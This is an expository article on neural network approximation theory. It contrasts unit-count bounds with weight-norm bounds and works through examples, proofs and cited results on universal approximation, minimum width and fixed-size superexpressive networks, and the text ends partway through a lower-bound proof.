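# Counting units and measuring weights: two approximation theories for neural networks

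## What do the two theories measure?

Approximation theory for neural networks is the branch of mathematics that studies how closely a network can approximate a given function, and how large the network must be to do so. A neural network is itself a function that takes in a list of numbers, passes them through many copies of one simple operation, called units, and returns a number. Its adjustable numbers, called weights, determine which function it computes, and training changes the weights until the output fits a set of examples. The older theory measures a network's size by the number of units, while the newer one uses the total magnitude of the weights and allows any number of units. The same function can require a small network by one measure and a large one by the other.

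### A network with one hidden layer

Let the input be x = (x₁, …, x_d), a list of d numbers. A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the total. The activation in most of the theory below is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the usual notation is [t]+. A network with one hidden layer of k such units computes

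h(x) = b₀ + Σᵢ aᵢ [wᵢ·x + bᵢ]+,  where i runs from 1 to k.

Here wᵢ is the list of input weights of unit i, wᵢ·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, bᵢ is the unit's bias, aᵢ is its output weight, and b₀ is a constant added at the end. With a single input, the graph of one unit is flat on one side of a point and slopes in a straight line on the other. The graph of the whole network is then a broken line with at most one kink per unit.

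The width of a network is the number of units in its largest hidden layer, and its depth is the number of layers of weights. The formula above has depth 2 because it has two layers of weights, the wᵢ and the aᵢ. In a depth-3 network, the outputs of the first hidden layer replace x as the inputs to another hidden layer. Some authors define depth differently. Li and Yang (2026) count only hidden layers in *Error bounds in Sobolev norms for approximations*, so the network above has depth 1 in their theorems.

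The approximation error is the gap between the network h and the target function f. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) uses the most common measure, the largest value of |f(x) − h(x)| over a bounded region of inputs. Other work averages the gap over the region, which is a weaker requirement because a network with a small average error can still be badly wrong on a small part of the region. Theorems usually cover a whole class of target functions, and the error is then that of the best network for the hardest function in the class.

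Generalisation differs from approximation because someone training a network does not know f and has only a finite number of examples of it. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) defines the generalisation error as the expected squared difference between the network's output and the correct answer on a fresh example, and the sample loss as the average squared difference over the training examples. A network can do badly on fresh examples because no permitted network is close to f (approximation error), or because a good one exists but there are too few examples to single it out (estimation error). *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) describes the textbook view that adding units lowers approximation error and eventually raises estimation error. Approximation theory itself deals only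 with approximation error, but the choice between counting units and measuring weights also affects estimation error, because it determines which networks are permitted.

### The two questions

Fix a target f, a bounded region of inputs and an error ε > 0, and consider all networks of a given depth that stay within ε of f on that region.

- The size question: what is the smallest number of units among these networks, if the weights may be as large as one likes?
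- The norm question: what is the smallest weight norm among these networks, if there may be as many units as one likes?

The weight norm measures the total size of a network's weights, usually based on the sum of their squares. Reducing the error tolerance ε can rule out networks but cannot add any, so neither the minimum number of units nor the minimum weight norm can decrease. The representation cost of f is the limit of the minimum norm as ε goes to zero, and it may be infinite.

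Each theory limits either the number of units or how large the weights are, and leaves the other unrestricted. Parkinson and colleagues connect width with memory, since every additional unit adds weights that a computer has to store. Large weights need much less extra memory, since a whole number as large as 2 to the power 100 takes about 100 binary digits. The interest in norms comes from learning, where modern networks often have more weights than training examples and the number of weights alone gives no useful guarantee about new data. Even so, Maiale and colleagues observe that most published rates are stated in terms of network size.

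Each measure can change while the other stays fixed, even for a network that starts with one unit. The network h(x) = [x]+ has one input and one unit, with input weight 1 and output weight 1. Replacing the unit with k identical copies, each with output weight 1/k, raises the number of units from 1 to k but leaves the function and the sum of the absolute output weights unchanged. Multiplying the original unit's output weight by 1,000 instead raises that sum from 1 to 1,000 and leaves the number of units at 1.

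The copying example is weak because its identical units can be merged back into one. Giving each copy a different bias fixes this. The units then switch on at k different points, and the network's output is a broken line with k kinks. A network with one hidden layer needs at least k units to reproduce that line exactly, because each unit supplies at most one kink. The absolute values of the output weights still sum to 1.

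### Why the cost belongs to the function

Both changes above kept the input weight at 1, and this was necessary. For any positive number c, multiplying the argument of a ReLU by c multiplies its output by c. It follows that

a[w·x + b]+ = (a/c)[cw·x + cb]+.

One can therefore multiply a unit's input weights and bias by c and divide its output weight by c without changing the function. This is the rescaling identity. With c = 1,000, the unit [x]+ acquires an input weight of 1,000 and an output weight of 0.001. A measure based only on output weights would fall by a factor of 1,000, and the sum of the squares of all the weights would rise from 2 to slightly more than 1,000,000, even though the function is the same.

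The identity holds for any activation whose output scales in proportion to its input, and *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) applies it to ReLUs and to pooling units, which select among their inputs by size. It fails for sigmoid units, which have an S-shaped activation. A sigmoid unit's output stays between 0 and 1 whatever its input weights are, so a bound on the output weights alone is meaningful. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) point out in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* that for ReLU networks it makes no sense to control the weights of only one layer.

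The remedy is to define the cost of a function as the minimum over all the networks that compute it. For a single hidden layer, part of this minimisation has a short solution, which Neyshabur and colleagues gave in 2014 and Savarese and colleagues repeated for networks whose biases carry no cost. Write |w| for the length of a unit's list of input weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. The arithmetic mean of two non-negative numbers is never below their geometric mean, so

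½(|w|² + a²) ≥ |w||a|,

with equality when |w| = |a|. Rescaling leaves the right-hand side unchanged and can always make the two sides equal. After the best rescaling, then, half the sum of squares equals the sum of |wᵢ||aᵢ| over the units. One may equally well rescale every unit so that |wᵢ| = 1, and then the cost is just the sum of the absolute output weights. This is the quantity that the one-unit example tracked, and it explains how a penalty on squares turns into a sum of absolute values.

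Like rescaling, adding the pair 5[x]+ and −5[x]+ to any network leaves its function unchanged. The pair adds two units and a good deal of weight, so the minimum has to range over these rewritings too. Likewise, a function belongs to the class of networks with at most N units per layer if at least one way of writing it fits the limit.

Two networks that compute the same function can still behave differently in training. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) ran ordinary gradient-based training on images of handwritten digits from two starting points that computed the same function. One was a network with evenly sized weights, and the other was a rescaled copy with very uneven weights. Training went far worse from the copy. The rescaling identity therefore justifies only a definition of cost, not a conclusion about how networks train.

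### Three measures of magnitude

Different theorems use different measures of weight magnitude. Three of them recur, and a small network with one input shows how they differ:

h(x) = [4x]+ − 9[x − 1]+.

The function is zero for negative x, rises with slope 4 until x = 1, and then falls with slope −5. The network that computes it has input weights 4 and 1, output weights 1 and −9, and a single nonzero bias, −1.

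The parameter radius is the largest absolute value of any weight or bias, here 9. *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts a limit T on this radius and also limits the width. The classical theory of size is the case where T is infinite.

The sum of squares is 4² + 1² + 1² + 9² = 99. Savarese and colleagues halve this sum and leave out the biases, whereas Parkinson and colleagues include the biases and divide by the depth. Comparing raw values from different papers is therefore unsafe, and leaving out the biases can change which functions have low values.

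The path norm is the sum, over all routes from an input to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along each route. This network has two routes, with products 4 × 1 = 4 and 1 × 9 = 9, so its path norm is 13. The steepest slope of h is only 5, because the two units partly cancel where both are active. The number of routes grows quickly with depth. A network with two hidden layers of 4,000 units, the size that Neyshabur and colleagues trained, has 16 million routes between each input and each output. The path norm can be computed without listing them by replacing every weight with its absolute value, dropping the biases, setting every input to 1 and reading off the output.

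The figures below leave out biases by using only the routes that start at an input. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) also counts routes that start at a hidden unit, with that unit's bias as the first factor, which would add 1 × 9 = 9 to the 13.

The table compares the network as written with two other networks that compute the same function. The balanced version is 2[2x]+ − 3[3x − 3]+, which comes from rescaling the units by c = 1/2 and c = 3. The split version replaces each balanced unit with four copies and halves all their weights and biases.

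| | As written | Balanced | Balanced and split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Parameter radius | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Sum of squares | 99 | 26 | 26 |
| Path norm | 13 | 13 | 13 |

Only the path norm is the same in all three columns. Rescaling a unit multiplies one factor on each route through it by c and divides the next by c, so no product changes. The sum of squares depends on the scaling, and its smallest value, 26, is twice the path norm, as the inequality above requires. With several inputs, half the smallest sum of squares can be less than the path norm. For example, a unit with input weights 3 and 4 contributes their Euclidean length, 5, times the output weight to the first quantity, and their total, 7, times the output weight to the second. In general, the two differ by at most a factor of the square root of the number of inputs.

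The parameter radius behaves differently from the two totals. It fell from 3 to 1.5 when the number of units rose from 2 to 8, because it limits each weight separately and many small weights can together replace a large one. We can therefore infer little about a network's total magnitude from a small radius unless we also know the number of units.

Li and Yang's "path norm constraint" bounds a different quantity, a product with one factor per layer. Each layer's factor is the largest sum, over its units, of the absolute incoming weights and absolute bias, and a hidden layer's factor is raised to 1 if it is smaller. The product for the example network is 4 × 10 = 40 as written and 6 × 5 = 30 once balanced, so it does depend on the scaling. For one hidden layer with bounded input weights and biases, Li and Yang reduce the constraint, up to a constant factor, to a bound on the sum of the absolute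 output weights, so the two uses of "path norm" nearly agree in that case.

### Who asked first

The question of how large a network must be grew out of two 1989 papers, Cybenko's *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White's *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*. Both studied whether one hidden layer of sigmoid-type units can approximate any continuous function. Cybenko's theorem limits neither the number of units nor the size of the weights. He called the number of units the important open question and suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Hornik and colleagues also wrote that their results did not address how many units a given accuracy takes.

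The idea of measuring a network's weights came from learning theory. In *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (1996), Bartlett argued that a classifier's performance on new data depends on the magnitude of its weights and not on their number. His networks could have any number of hidden units. He left open which functions a network with small weights can approximate.

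Savarese and colleagues took up that question in 2019, and wrote that they knew of no earlier work on the norm needed for approximation. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) credits them with starting the study of it. However, as both papers discuss, earlier work on counting units had often bounded the weights too, which gives an upper limit on the norm required, though often a very loose one. The closest precedent is Andrew Barron's 1993 analysis of sigmoid networks. He controlled the output weights, but the input weights in his construction grow without limit as the approximation improves, and he did not track the norm of the whole network.

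## How many units does a given accuracy require?

The theory of network size starts from the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units. The theorem does not give the number of units needed, which depends on how smooth the function is, how many inputs it has and which activation the units use.

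### The universal approximation theorem

For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region of inputs, and any error ε > 0, the theorem guarantees that some network with one hidden layer stays within ε of f everywhere on the region. Cybenko proved this for every continuous sigmoidal activation, meaning one that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞. Hornik and colleagues proved it in the same year for sigmoidal activations that never decrease.

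Four years later, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that a continuous activation makes the theorem true if and only if it is not a polynomial. If the activation is t², for example, every unit computes a quadratic function of the inputs, and any sum of quadratic functions is still quadratic. The biases matter too. Without them, units with the activation sin(t) compute only odd functions, for which h(−x) = −h(x), and no sum of odd functions comes close to cos(x) on the interval from −1 to 1.

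### A proof with sigmoid units

The proof below is for the logistic sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). It reduces the problem to one variable, as Leshno and colleagues do. It also uses a staircase construction from Mukherjee and Talukdar's *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) and Cybenko's method of making sigmoids steep enough to approximate steps.

1. Reduce the problem to one variable. The function cos(w·x + c) depends on the inputs only through the single number w·x. The product of two such cosines is half the sum of two others, so multiplying sums of cosines gives more sums of cosines. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a standard result about families with this property, then implies that sums of cosines can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. It remains to approximate each cosine, which is a function g of one number t.

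2. Build a staircase. Rescale t so that it runs from 0 to 1, and let C be the Lipschitz constant of g, its steepest slope. Cut the interval into m equal pieces and, on each piece, use the value of g at the left end. This staircase is never more than C/m away from g. It consists of a constant plus m − 1 steps at the points j/m, and no step is higher than C/m.

3. Replace each step with a sigmoid. For large λ, the unit σ(λ(t − j/m)) is close to a step from 0 to 1 at j/m. At a distance r from the jump, the two differ by less than e^(−λr). For any t, at most one jump is closer than 1/(2m), and the unit at that jump adds an error of at most C/m. The step heights sum to at most C in absolute value, so the other units together add at most C·e^(−λ/(2m)).

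4. Choose the steepness. Setting λ = 2m·ln(m) makes the last term C/m, and the total error is then at most 3C/m.

For C = 1 and an error of 0.01, this gives m = 300, so the network has 299 units with input weights of about 3,400. The absolute values of the output weights sum to at most 1 at every accuracy, but the input weights grow without limit as the error shrinks, slightly faster than the number of units.

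Cybenko's own proof is by contradiction and does not construct a network. He supposed that the networks fail to approximate some continuous function. Then there is a weighting of the points in the input region, with positive and negative values that are not all zero, under which every unit averages to zero. As a sigmoid becomes steeper, it approaches a step across a flat boundary, so the weighting must also sum to zero on each side of every such boundary. Only a weighting that is zero everywhere can do this, which contradicts the assumption. The argument relies on arbitrarily steep sigmoids and does not give a unit count.

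In the proof by Leshno and colleagues, the output weights grow instead. For a smooth activation σ and a small number c, the difference (σ(cx + b) − σ(b))/c is close to σ′(b)·x. Higher differences give x², x³ and every other power, and sums of powers can approximate any continuous function of one variable. The k-th power requires dividing by cᵏ, so the output weights become very large as c goes to zero.

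### Narrow networks

The universal approximation theorem fixes the depth at 2 and lets the width grow, but one can also fix the width and add layers. *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (2017) contains the first approximation theorem for fixed width. For d inputs, ReLU networks of width d + 4 can approximate any function f with a finite integral over the whole input space. The error is the integral of |f − h|, where h is the network's output. Width d is too small, because the error is then either infinite or equal to the integral of |f|, which is the error from outputting zero everywhere.

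Their construction handles one small cube of the input space at a time. For d inputs, each layer has d units that pass the inputs along, two that store the running total from earlier cubes, and two that compute the current cube's contribution. Each cube requires a block of 4d + 1 layers. For 10 inputs, a block has roughly 41 layers of 14 units, or 574 units. Networks this narrow can be universal, but a grid with ten cubes along each side requires 10 billion blocks, or about 5.7 trillion units.

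On a bounded region, the minimum width depends on how one measures the error. Kim, Min and Park (2023) proved in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation Using ReLU Networks on Compact Domain* that, for the average error and a single output, the minimum for ReLU networks is exactly d, or 2 if there is only one input. A network with fewer than d units in its first layer depends on fewer than d weighted sums of the inputs, so its output is constant along some direction. It therefore cannot approximate a function like |x|², which changes in every direction.

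When accuracy is measured by the largest error, the minimum width is d + 1. Hanin and Sellke established this for ReLU networks in 2017. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (2025) gives bounds that imply the same value for several variants of ReLU, and *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) proves that every continuous monotone activation requires a width of at least d + 1.

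An example with two inputs shows why the extra unit is needed. Suppose the target is 1 on a circle and 0 at its centre. A layer of width 2 maps the plane to itself, and with a monotone activation this map is one-to-one or a limit of one-to-one maps. A continuous one-to-one map sends the centre to a point inside the image of the circle. The output is a weighted sum, so the image points where it exceeds 1/2 all lie on one side of a straight line. If the image of the whole circle is on that side, so is everything inside it, and the output exceeds 1/2 at the centre, where it should be 0. A small average error is easier to achieve because the network can be wrong on a thin gap in the circle and add almost nothing to the average.

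Less is known about networks with several outputs. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* gives an exact minimum width of 2d + 1 for networks with d inputs and 2d outputs that use ELU or SELU, two variants of ReLU. According to *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (2025), earlier work had found exact minimum widths only for ReLU and its variants.

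### Why a rate needs a class of functions

No single unit count guarantees a given accuracy for all continuous functions, even if their values stay between −1 and 1. With one input, a network with one hidden layer of k ReLUs is a broken line with at most k + 1 pieces, and each piece crosses zero at most once. If a wave swings between 1 and −1 and changes sign k + 2 times, any function within 1/2 of it must change sign at least as often, so k units are too few. Such a wave exists for every k, so a rate can hold only for a restricted class of functions, usually one with a limit on the size of the derivatives.

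Universality also has little bearing on learning, because training may never find suitable weights even if they exist. Leshno and colleagues explicitly set learning aside and asked only which functions a network can approximate when its weights can be chosen freely.

### The unit count for x²

We can count units exactly for the function x² on the interval from 0 to 1. We cut the interval into n equal pieces and join the points on the curve at the ends of each piece with a straight line. On a piece from a to b, the line lies above the curve by (x − a)(b − x). This gap is largest at the midpoint, where it is (b − a)²/4 = 1/(4n²). An error of 0.0001 therefore requires 50 pieces.

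The ReLU network that computes this broken line is

h(x) = (1/n)[x]+ + (2/n) Σⱼ [x − j/n]+,  where j runs from 1 to n − 1.

The network has n units, so 50 pieces require 50 units. All the input weights are 1, and the output weights sum to 2 − 1/n. As the error shrinks, the number of units grows without bound, but the sum of the output weights stays below 2.

Some broken lines approximate x² better than one that joins points on the curve, but not by much. On an interval of length r, every straight line differs from x² by at least r²/8 at some point. If the broken line has k pieces, at least one has length 1/k or more, so the error is at least 1/(8k²). An error of 0.0001 therefore requires at least 36 pieces, which takes at least 35 units in one hidden layer. With either kind of broken line, the number of units is proportional to 1/√ε, so reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes ten times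 as many units. Extra layers can reduce this count considerably.

The growth comes from the ReLU, whose straight pieces can never match a curve exactly. Softplus, the function ln(1 + e^t), is a smooth version of the ReLU, and two softplus units are enough at every accuracy. Write S for softplus and consider

h(x) = (4/c²)(S(cx) + S(−cx) − 2 ln 2).

This differs from x² by at most c²/24 on the interval, and is an example of the finite differences that Leshno and colleagues use. Setting c² = 24ε keeps the error within ε and makes both output weights 1/(6ε). The weights are about 1,667 for an error of 0.0001 and about 167 million for an error of one billionth. A unit count is therefore meaningful only for a stated activation, and a network with few units can have very large weights.

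### More inputs and more derivatives

For functions of d inputs, the standard rate comes from cutting the unit cube into n small cubes, each with side n^(−1/d). Suppose that all derivatives of f up to order s are at most 1 in size. On a cube of side r, a polynomial of degree s − 1 can match f to within a constant times r^s. The overall error is therefore a constant times

n^(−s/d).

Each polynomial has a fixed number of coefficients, so the number of parameters is proportional to n. The broken line for x² is the case d = 1 and s = 2, where the error falls as n^(−2).

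This argument concerns polynomials on separate cubes, but networks can reach the same rate. Mhaskar proved in the 1990s that n smooth sigmoidal units in one hidden layer are enough. *Optimal Sobolev Approximation by Deterministic and Random Shallow Sigmoidal Networks* (Fu and Wang, 2026) starts from this result.

Solving for n gives about ε^(−d/s) parameters for an error of ε. The table lists this number for an error of 0.01, with the constant set to 1.

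| Derivatives | 1 input | 10 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰⁰ |
| 2 | 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 10 | about 2 | 100 | 10²⁰ |

The number of units grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is known as the curse of dimensionality. Extra smoothness offsets this growth only if s grows along with d. Constants can increase the number of units further. Mukherjee and Talukdar present a theorem by Kohler and Langer (2021) in which a deep ReLU network has an error of order M^(−2p) for functions of smoothness p. For 10 inputs and functions whose first derivatives have a bounded Lipschitz constant, the theorem uses a width of about 144 million times M^10. That width is sufficient but may be far more than necessary.

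Other function classes avoid the curse of dimensionality in the exponent. For the class that Barron studied in 1993, the average error with n units falls as n^(−1/2), regardless of the number of inputs.

### Can any method beat this rate?

DeVore, Howard and Micchelli addressed this question in 1989 for all methods with n parameters, including neural networks. Siegel (2024) sets out their framework in *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Manifold Widths of Sobolev and Besov Spaces*. A method consists of one map that assigns n numbers to each target function and another that turns any n numbers into an approximation. If both maps are continuous, the error for the hardest function of d variables with s derivatives is at least a constant times n^(−s/d).

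For the largest error over the region, the proof has four steps.

1. Cut the unit cube into at least n + 1 small cubes with sides of about n^(−1/d), and place a smooth bump in each of n + 1 of them. The limit on the derivatives allows each bump a height of about n^(−s/d).

2. Form target functions by multiplying each bump by a number between −1 and 1, with at least one of the numbers equal to 1 or −1. These targets make up the surface of a cube with n + 1 dimensions. That surface is a distorted sphere, and for every target f it also contains −f.

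3. Apply the Borsuk–Ulam theorem. If one assigns n numbers continuously to the points of such a sphere, some pair of opposite points receives the same n numbers. For n = 2, this implies that at any moment two opposite points on the Earth have the same temperature and the same air pressure.

4. Some f and its opposite −f therefore have identical parameters, and the method returns the same approximation for both. The two targets differ by twice the height of a bump at some point, so the approximation is wrong by at least the height of one bump for f or for −f.

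The 1989 proof left out cases in which the error measure is weaker than the measure of smoothness, such as average error for functions whose derivatives are bounded at every point. One tall bump among many adds very little to an average. Siegel covered these cases with a family of target functions, each with at least half its bumps at full height.

The assumption that the parameters depend continuously on the target function matters a great deal here. As Siegel notes, without it a single number could specify any function in the class, because a space-filling curve can pass through the whole class. Leshno and colleagues describe a similar possibility for networks, in which a continuous activation is designed so that a single unit can approximate any continuous function of one input to any accuracy. One way is to lay a long list of sample functions end to end along the graph of the activation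 and use the weight and bias to select the right stretch. A slight change in the target can then move the selection to a distant stretch, so the parameters jump.

Ordinary networks can also require a discontinuous rule for choosing the network. Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt proved that, for a family of error measures that includes the mean square, no continuous rule for choosing a network of fixed size always comes within a fixed distance of the best available network. Their theorem concerns all target functions for which the error measure is finite, a much larger set than a smoothness class. Still, it suggests that requiring continuity is a substantial restriction. The 1989 bound applies to methods that respond stably to the target, so networks that store information in the digits of their weights may beat it.

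### Which networks reach the rate?

Researchers have recently studied how much freedom a network needs to reach the rate n^(−s/d). One can fix all the input weights and biases before seeing the target and fit only the output weights. A lower bound of the same order then holds without assuming continuity, because it applies to the best output weights however one finds them. Bi and Deng (2026), in *Fully Deterministic Shallow Neural Networks with Localized Activations*, match this bound with explicit formulas for every input weight and bias. Their units have a bell-shaped activation, either e^(−t²) or the difference of two shifted sigmoid-type curves. With n units, the input weights are at most of order n^(1/d), and the sum of the absolute output weights grows no faster than a power of n. The same network also approximates the target's derivatives, but at a slower rate. For a target with two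 inputs and four derivatives, the mean-square error falls as n^(−2) for the function alone and as n^(−1.5) when it includes the first derivatives.

Fu and Wang obtained the same exponent for standard sigmoids, and showed that random input weights and biases reach it with high probability, up to a logarithmic factor. In their experiments with 2, 3 and 10 inputs, the error fell at close to the predicted rates. *Sharp Sobolev Approximation on General Domains by Linearized Shallow Networks* (Li, Mao and Xu, 2026) keeps the hidden parameters within fixed intervals for a class of very smooth activations, whereas an older construction can require an extremely small parameter scale. None of these results improves on Mhaskar's exponent, and his construction already fixed the hidden weights independently of the target. The newer work adds hidden weights that avoid extreme values or, in Fu and Wang's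 second construction, are drawn at random.

Beyond a certain point, a smoother target does not make the error of a ReLU network with one hidden layer fall any faster. Fu and Wang cite earlier work that puts this limit, for fixed features, at s = (d + 3)/2 derivatives, where d is the number of inputs. For one input the limit is two derivatives, which agrees with the count for x². For 10 inputs it is 6.5, so the error falls no faster than n^(−0.65) even if the target has 20 derivatives. Smooth units achieve n^(−2) for the same target.

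Adding layers raises this limit but does not remove it. In *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) considered ReLU networks with one input, width M, depth L and weights of any size. For sufficiently smooth targets, the worst-case error is at least of order M^(−2(L − 1)), up to logarithmic factors. The bound is M^(−2) at depth 2 and M^(−4) at depth 3. Known ReLU constructions avoid this bound by adding layers as the target becomes smoother or the required error smaller.

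Smooth activations do not have this limit. Liu and colleagues proved that networks with common smooth activations reach the rate n^(−s/d) for every s at a fixed depth, where n is now the total number of parameters. Depth 6 is enough for the mean-square error and depth 7 for the largest error. Earlier constructions with one hidden layer had the same rate but often used extremely large weights, whereas Liu and colleagues limit the weights to a power of 1/ε. For 10 inputs, five derivatives and a mean-square error of 0.01, their theorem gives a width of order 100 and about 10,000 parameters, but it allows weights of order 10⁴⁰. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the weights, and Liu and colleagues leave open what accuracy is possible when both width and weight size are fixed in advance.

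## Can larger weights replace units?

For some activations, larger weights can replace units completely. A network of fixed size can then approximate any continuous function to any accuracy by changing only its weights. ReLU and sigmoid networks cannot do this because they need more units to oscillate more often. For one activation, a 2026 result also determines the best accuracy possible when both the width and the size of the weights are fixed in advance, a question Liu and colleagues had left open.

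### One sine unit

Suppose that we want to label the points 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1 with the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1. Read as digits in base 4, these labels make the number 64 + 0 + 4 + 1 = 69. A single unit with a sine activation then does the labelling:

h(x) = sin((π/2) · 69x).

At x = 1/16, for example, 69x is 4.3125. The sine repeats each time 69x increases by 4, so only the remainder after dividing by 4 matters, which here is 0.3125. At each of the four points, the remainder is the label plus a fraction below 1/3, so the output is below 0.5 where the label is 0 and above 0.86 where it is 1.

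Each of the other labellings corresponds to a different whole number, and labelling m points spaced in this way requires a weight of order 4^m. The network still has only one unit, so the number of units doesn't limit how many points it can label in every possible way. *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024) uses the same encoding, with the labels stored as a base-4 fraction.

Limiting the weight limits the labellings a unit can produce. If the frequency must be a whole number from 1 to K, there are only K units, and they can produce every labelling of at most log₂K points. *Coresets for Data Discretization and Sine Wave Fitting* (2022) gives a logarithmic bound of this kind. The inputs also have to stay in a bounded region. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), a square-wave unit can produce every labelling of the points at distances 2, 4, 8 and so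 on, even though its input weight vector always has length 1.

The points also have to be suitably placed. Yarotsky (2023), in *Structure of universal formulas*, showed that no function of the form c·sin(ωx) has the signs +, +, +, −, + at five equally spaced points. If g₀, …, g₄ are its values there, then g₀ + g₂ = q·g₁ and g₂ + g₄ = q·g₃ with the same number q. These signs would make q positive in the first equation and negative in the second, which is impossible. Adding more sine units to the same layer does not remove the problem, because for any fixed number of them, the outputs at certain points satisfy a polynomial equation whatever the weights are. A universal network of fixed size therefore needs another layer to move the points into better positions before the periodic unit acts.

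### Packing a function into a weight

The simplest construction stores the function as a string of decimal digits.

1. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 into small cells and round the target to two decimals on each. Say the values are 0.37, 0.42, 0.45 and so on.

2. Write the values one after another as a single weight, s = 0.374245….

3. For an input x, compute the number k of its cell with a staircase function.

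4. Multiply s by 100^(k−1) and discard the whole part. For k = 2 this turns 37.4245… into 0.4245…, which is the second value with an error below 0.01.

Using more cells or more decimals lengthens s but adds no units. The network still needs a staircase function, an exponential to turn the cell number into a scale, and a periodic function to discard the leading digits.

Maiorov and Pinkus obtained the first universal network of fixed size in 1999 by placing sample functions along the graph of the activation, as in the single-unit example of Leshno and colleagues. They also rescaled and tilted each function so that the activation is smooth and increasing and has the overall shape of a sigmoid, as Shen, Yang and Zhang explain in *Deep Network Approximation* (2021). For one input, three units can then select a function and undo the rescaling, though the activation has no closed formula.

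Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, replaced it with ordinary functions, proving that a fixed architecture whose units use either sine or arcsine is enough. His network sends cell number n to aₙ = sin(wn) rather than writing out digits. For a suitable w these numbers are rationally independent, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero unless all the coefficients are. As a second weight s grows, the fractional parts of sa₁, sa₂, … then come arbitrarily close to every list of values between 0 and 1, so a single s can approximate the target's values on all the cells at once. Sine and arcsine also produce the staircase, since arcsin(sin(πx))/π is a triangle wave, and adding x to it gives flat steps joined by ramps. To avoid errors on the ramps, Yarotsky splits the target into four parts, each of which is zero wherever its own staircase is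 rising.

For more than one input, he and the others use Kolmogorov's superposition theorem of 1957. It writes every continuous function of d inputs as

f(x) = Σᵢ g(Σⱼ λⱼχᵢ(xⱼ)),  where i runs from 1 to 2d + 1 and j from 1 to d.

Only g, a function of one variable, depends on f. Replacing g and each χᵢ with a one-input network gives a d-input network whose size grows as d². The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a width of 2d² + d for a Maiorov–Pinkus type of activation, with which a single unit can approximate any continuous function of one variable.

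Shen and colleagues used a single simple activation, which is a triangle wave for positive arguments and t/(1 + |t|) for negative ones. For d inputs, a width of 36d(2d + 1) and 11 hidden layers are enough to approximate every continuous function on a cube to any accuracy. With 10 inputs, the width is 7,560 and the network has about 1.26 million nonzero weights and biases. According to *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026), a fixed-size network with this activation also approximates the first derivatives of any target whose second derivatives are bounded.

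In all these constructions the parameters can jump when the target changes slightly, so the lower bound of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli does not apply.

### The cost in digits

Nothing in these theorems makes the information in the target disappear. Yarotsky's 2023 paper gives a simple count. If p parameters have B bits each, and the network has to fit n independent values of size up to M with an error of ε, then

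n·log₂(M/ε) ≤ pB.

Fifteen parameters stored as 64-bit numbers hold 960 bits, enough for at most 144 values when M = 1 and the error is 0.01. Shen and colleagues call this problem the "curse of memory", because the precision may have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They also point out that extra units can replace large weights. If a small block of units replaces one multiplication by a large number, the weights shrink to about their square root. Repeating this step reduces the weights exponentially, while the network grows only linearly.

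Finding the weights is a separate difficulty. Yarotsky's proof contains a procedure for finding s, but he considers it infeasible even for a fairly small number of cells. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026) cites work in which networks with an adjustable version of the triangle-wave activation could be trained in practice. That is encouraging for the activation, but it is not evidence that training finds packed weights.

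### The exact exchange rate

In 2026, Li and colleagues determined, up to constant factors, how much width a larger weight saves with the Dyadic-Triangular Activation (DTA). The DTA equals 2^t − 1 for negative t, and for positive t it is a triangle wave that goes from 0 to 1 and back with period 2. It is continuous, stays between −1 and 1, and never has a slope above 1.

Their smallest network has four hidden layers, with seven units in total when there is one input. The first two layers compute the cell number k. The third turns k into 2^(−k/(n+1)), up to a constant, where n is the number of cells. The fourth multiplies this by one stored whole number and applies the triangle wave. For a target with slopes of at most 1 and a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the proof uses 283 cells and allows the stored number to have about 2,200 decimal digits.

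The log of the parameter radius T then grows as (1/ε)·log(1/ε). A second network, with six hidden layers and 16 units, removes the log(1/ε) factor. After suitable rounding, the values on neighbouring cells differ by at most one step, so the network stores a starting value for each block of cells and a string of moves of −1, 0 or +1, instead of every value in full. At an error of 0.01, the proofs bound log T by about 6,100 for this network and 5,000 for the smaller one, so the saving appears only at smaller errors.

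No fixed network can improve on the order 1/ε. The argument is easiest when we measure error as the largest error over the interval and take one input, slopes of at most 1 and ε = 0.01.

1. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 into 25 pieces of length 0.04. On each piece, let the target be a tent of height 0.02, either upright or upside down. This gives 2²⁵ targets, and any two of them differ by 0.04 at the tip of some tent.

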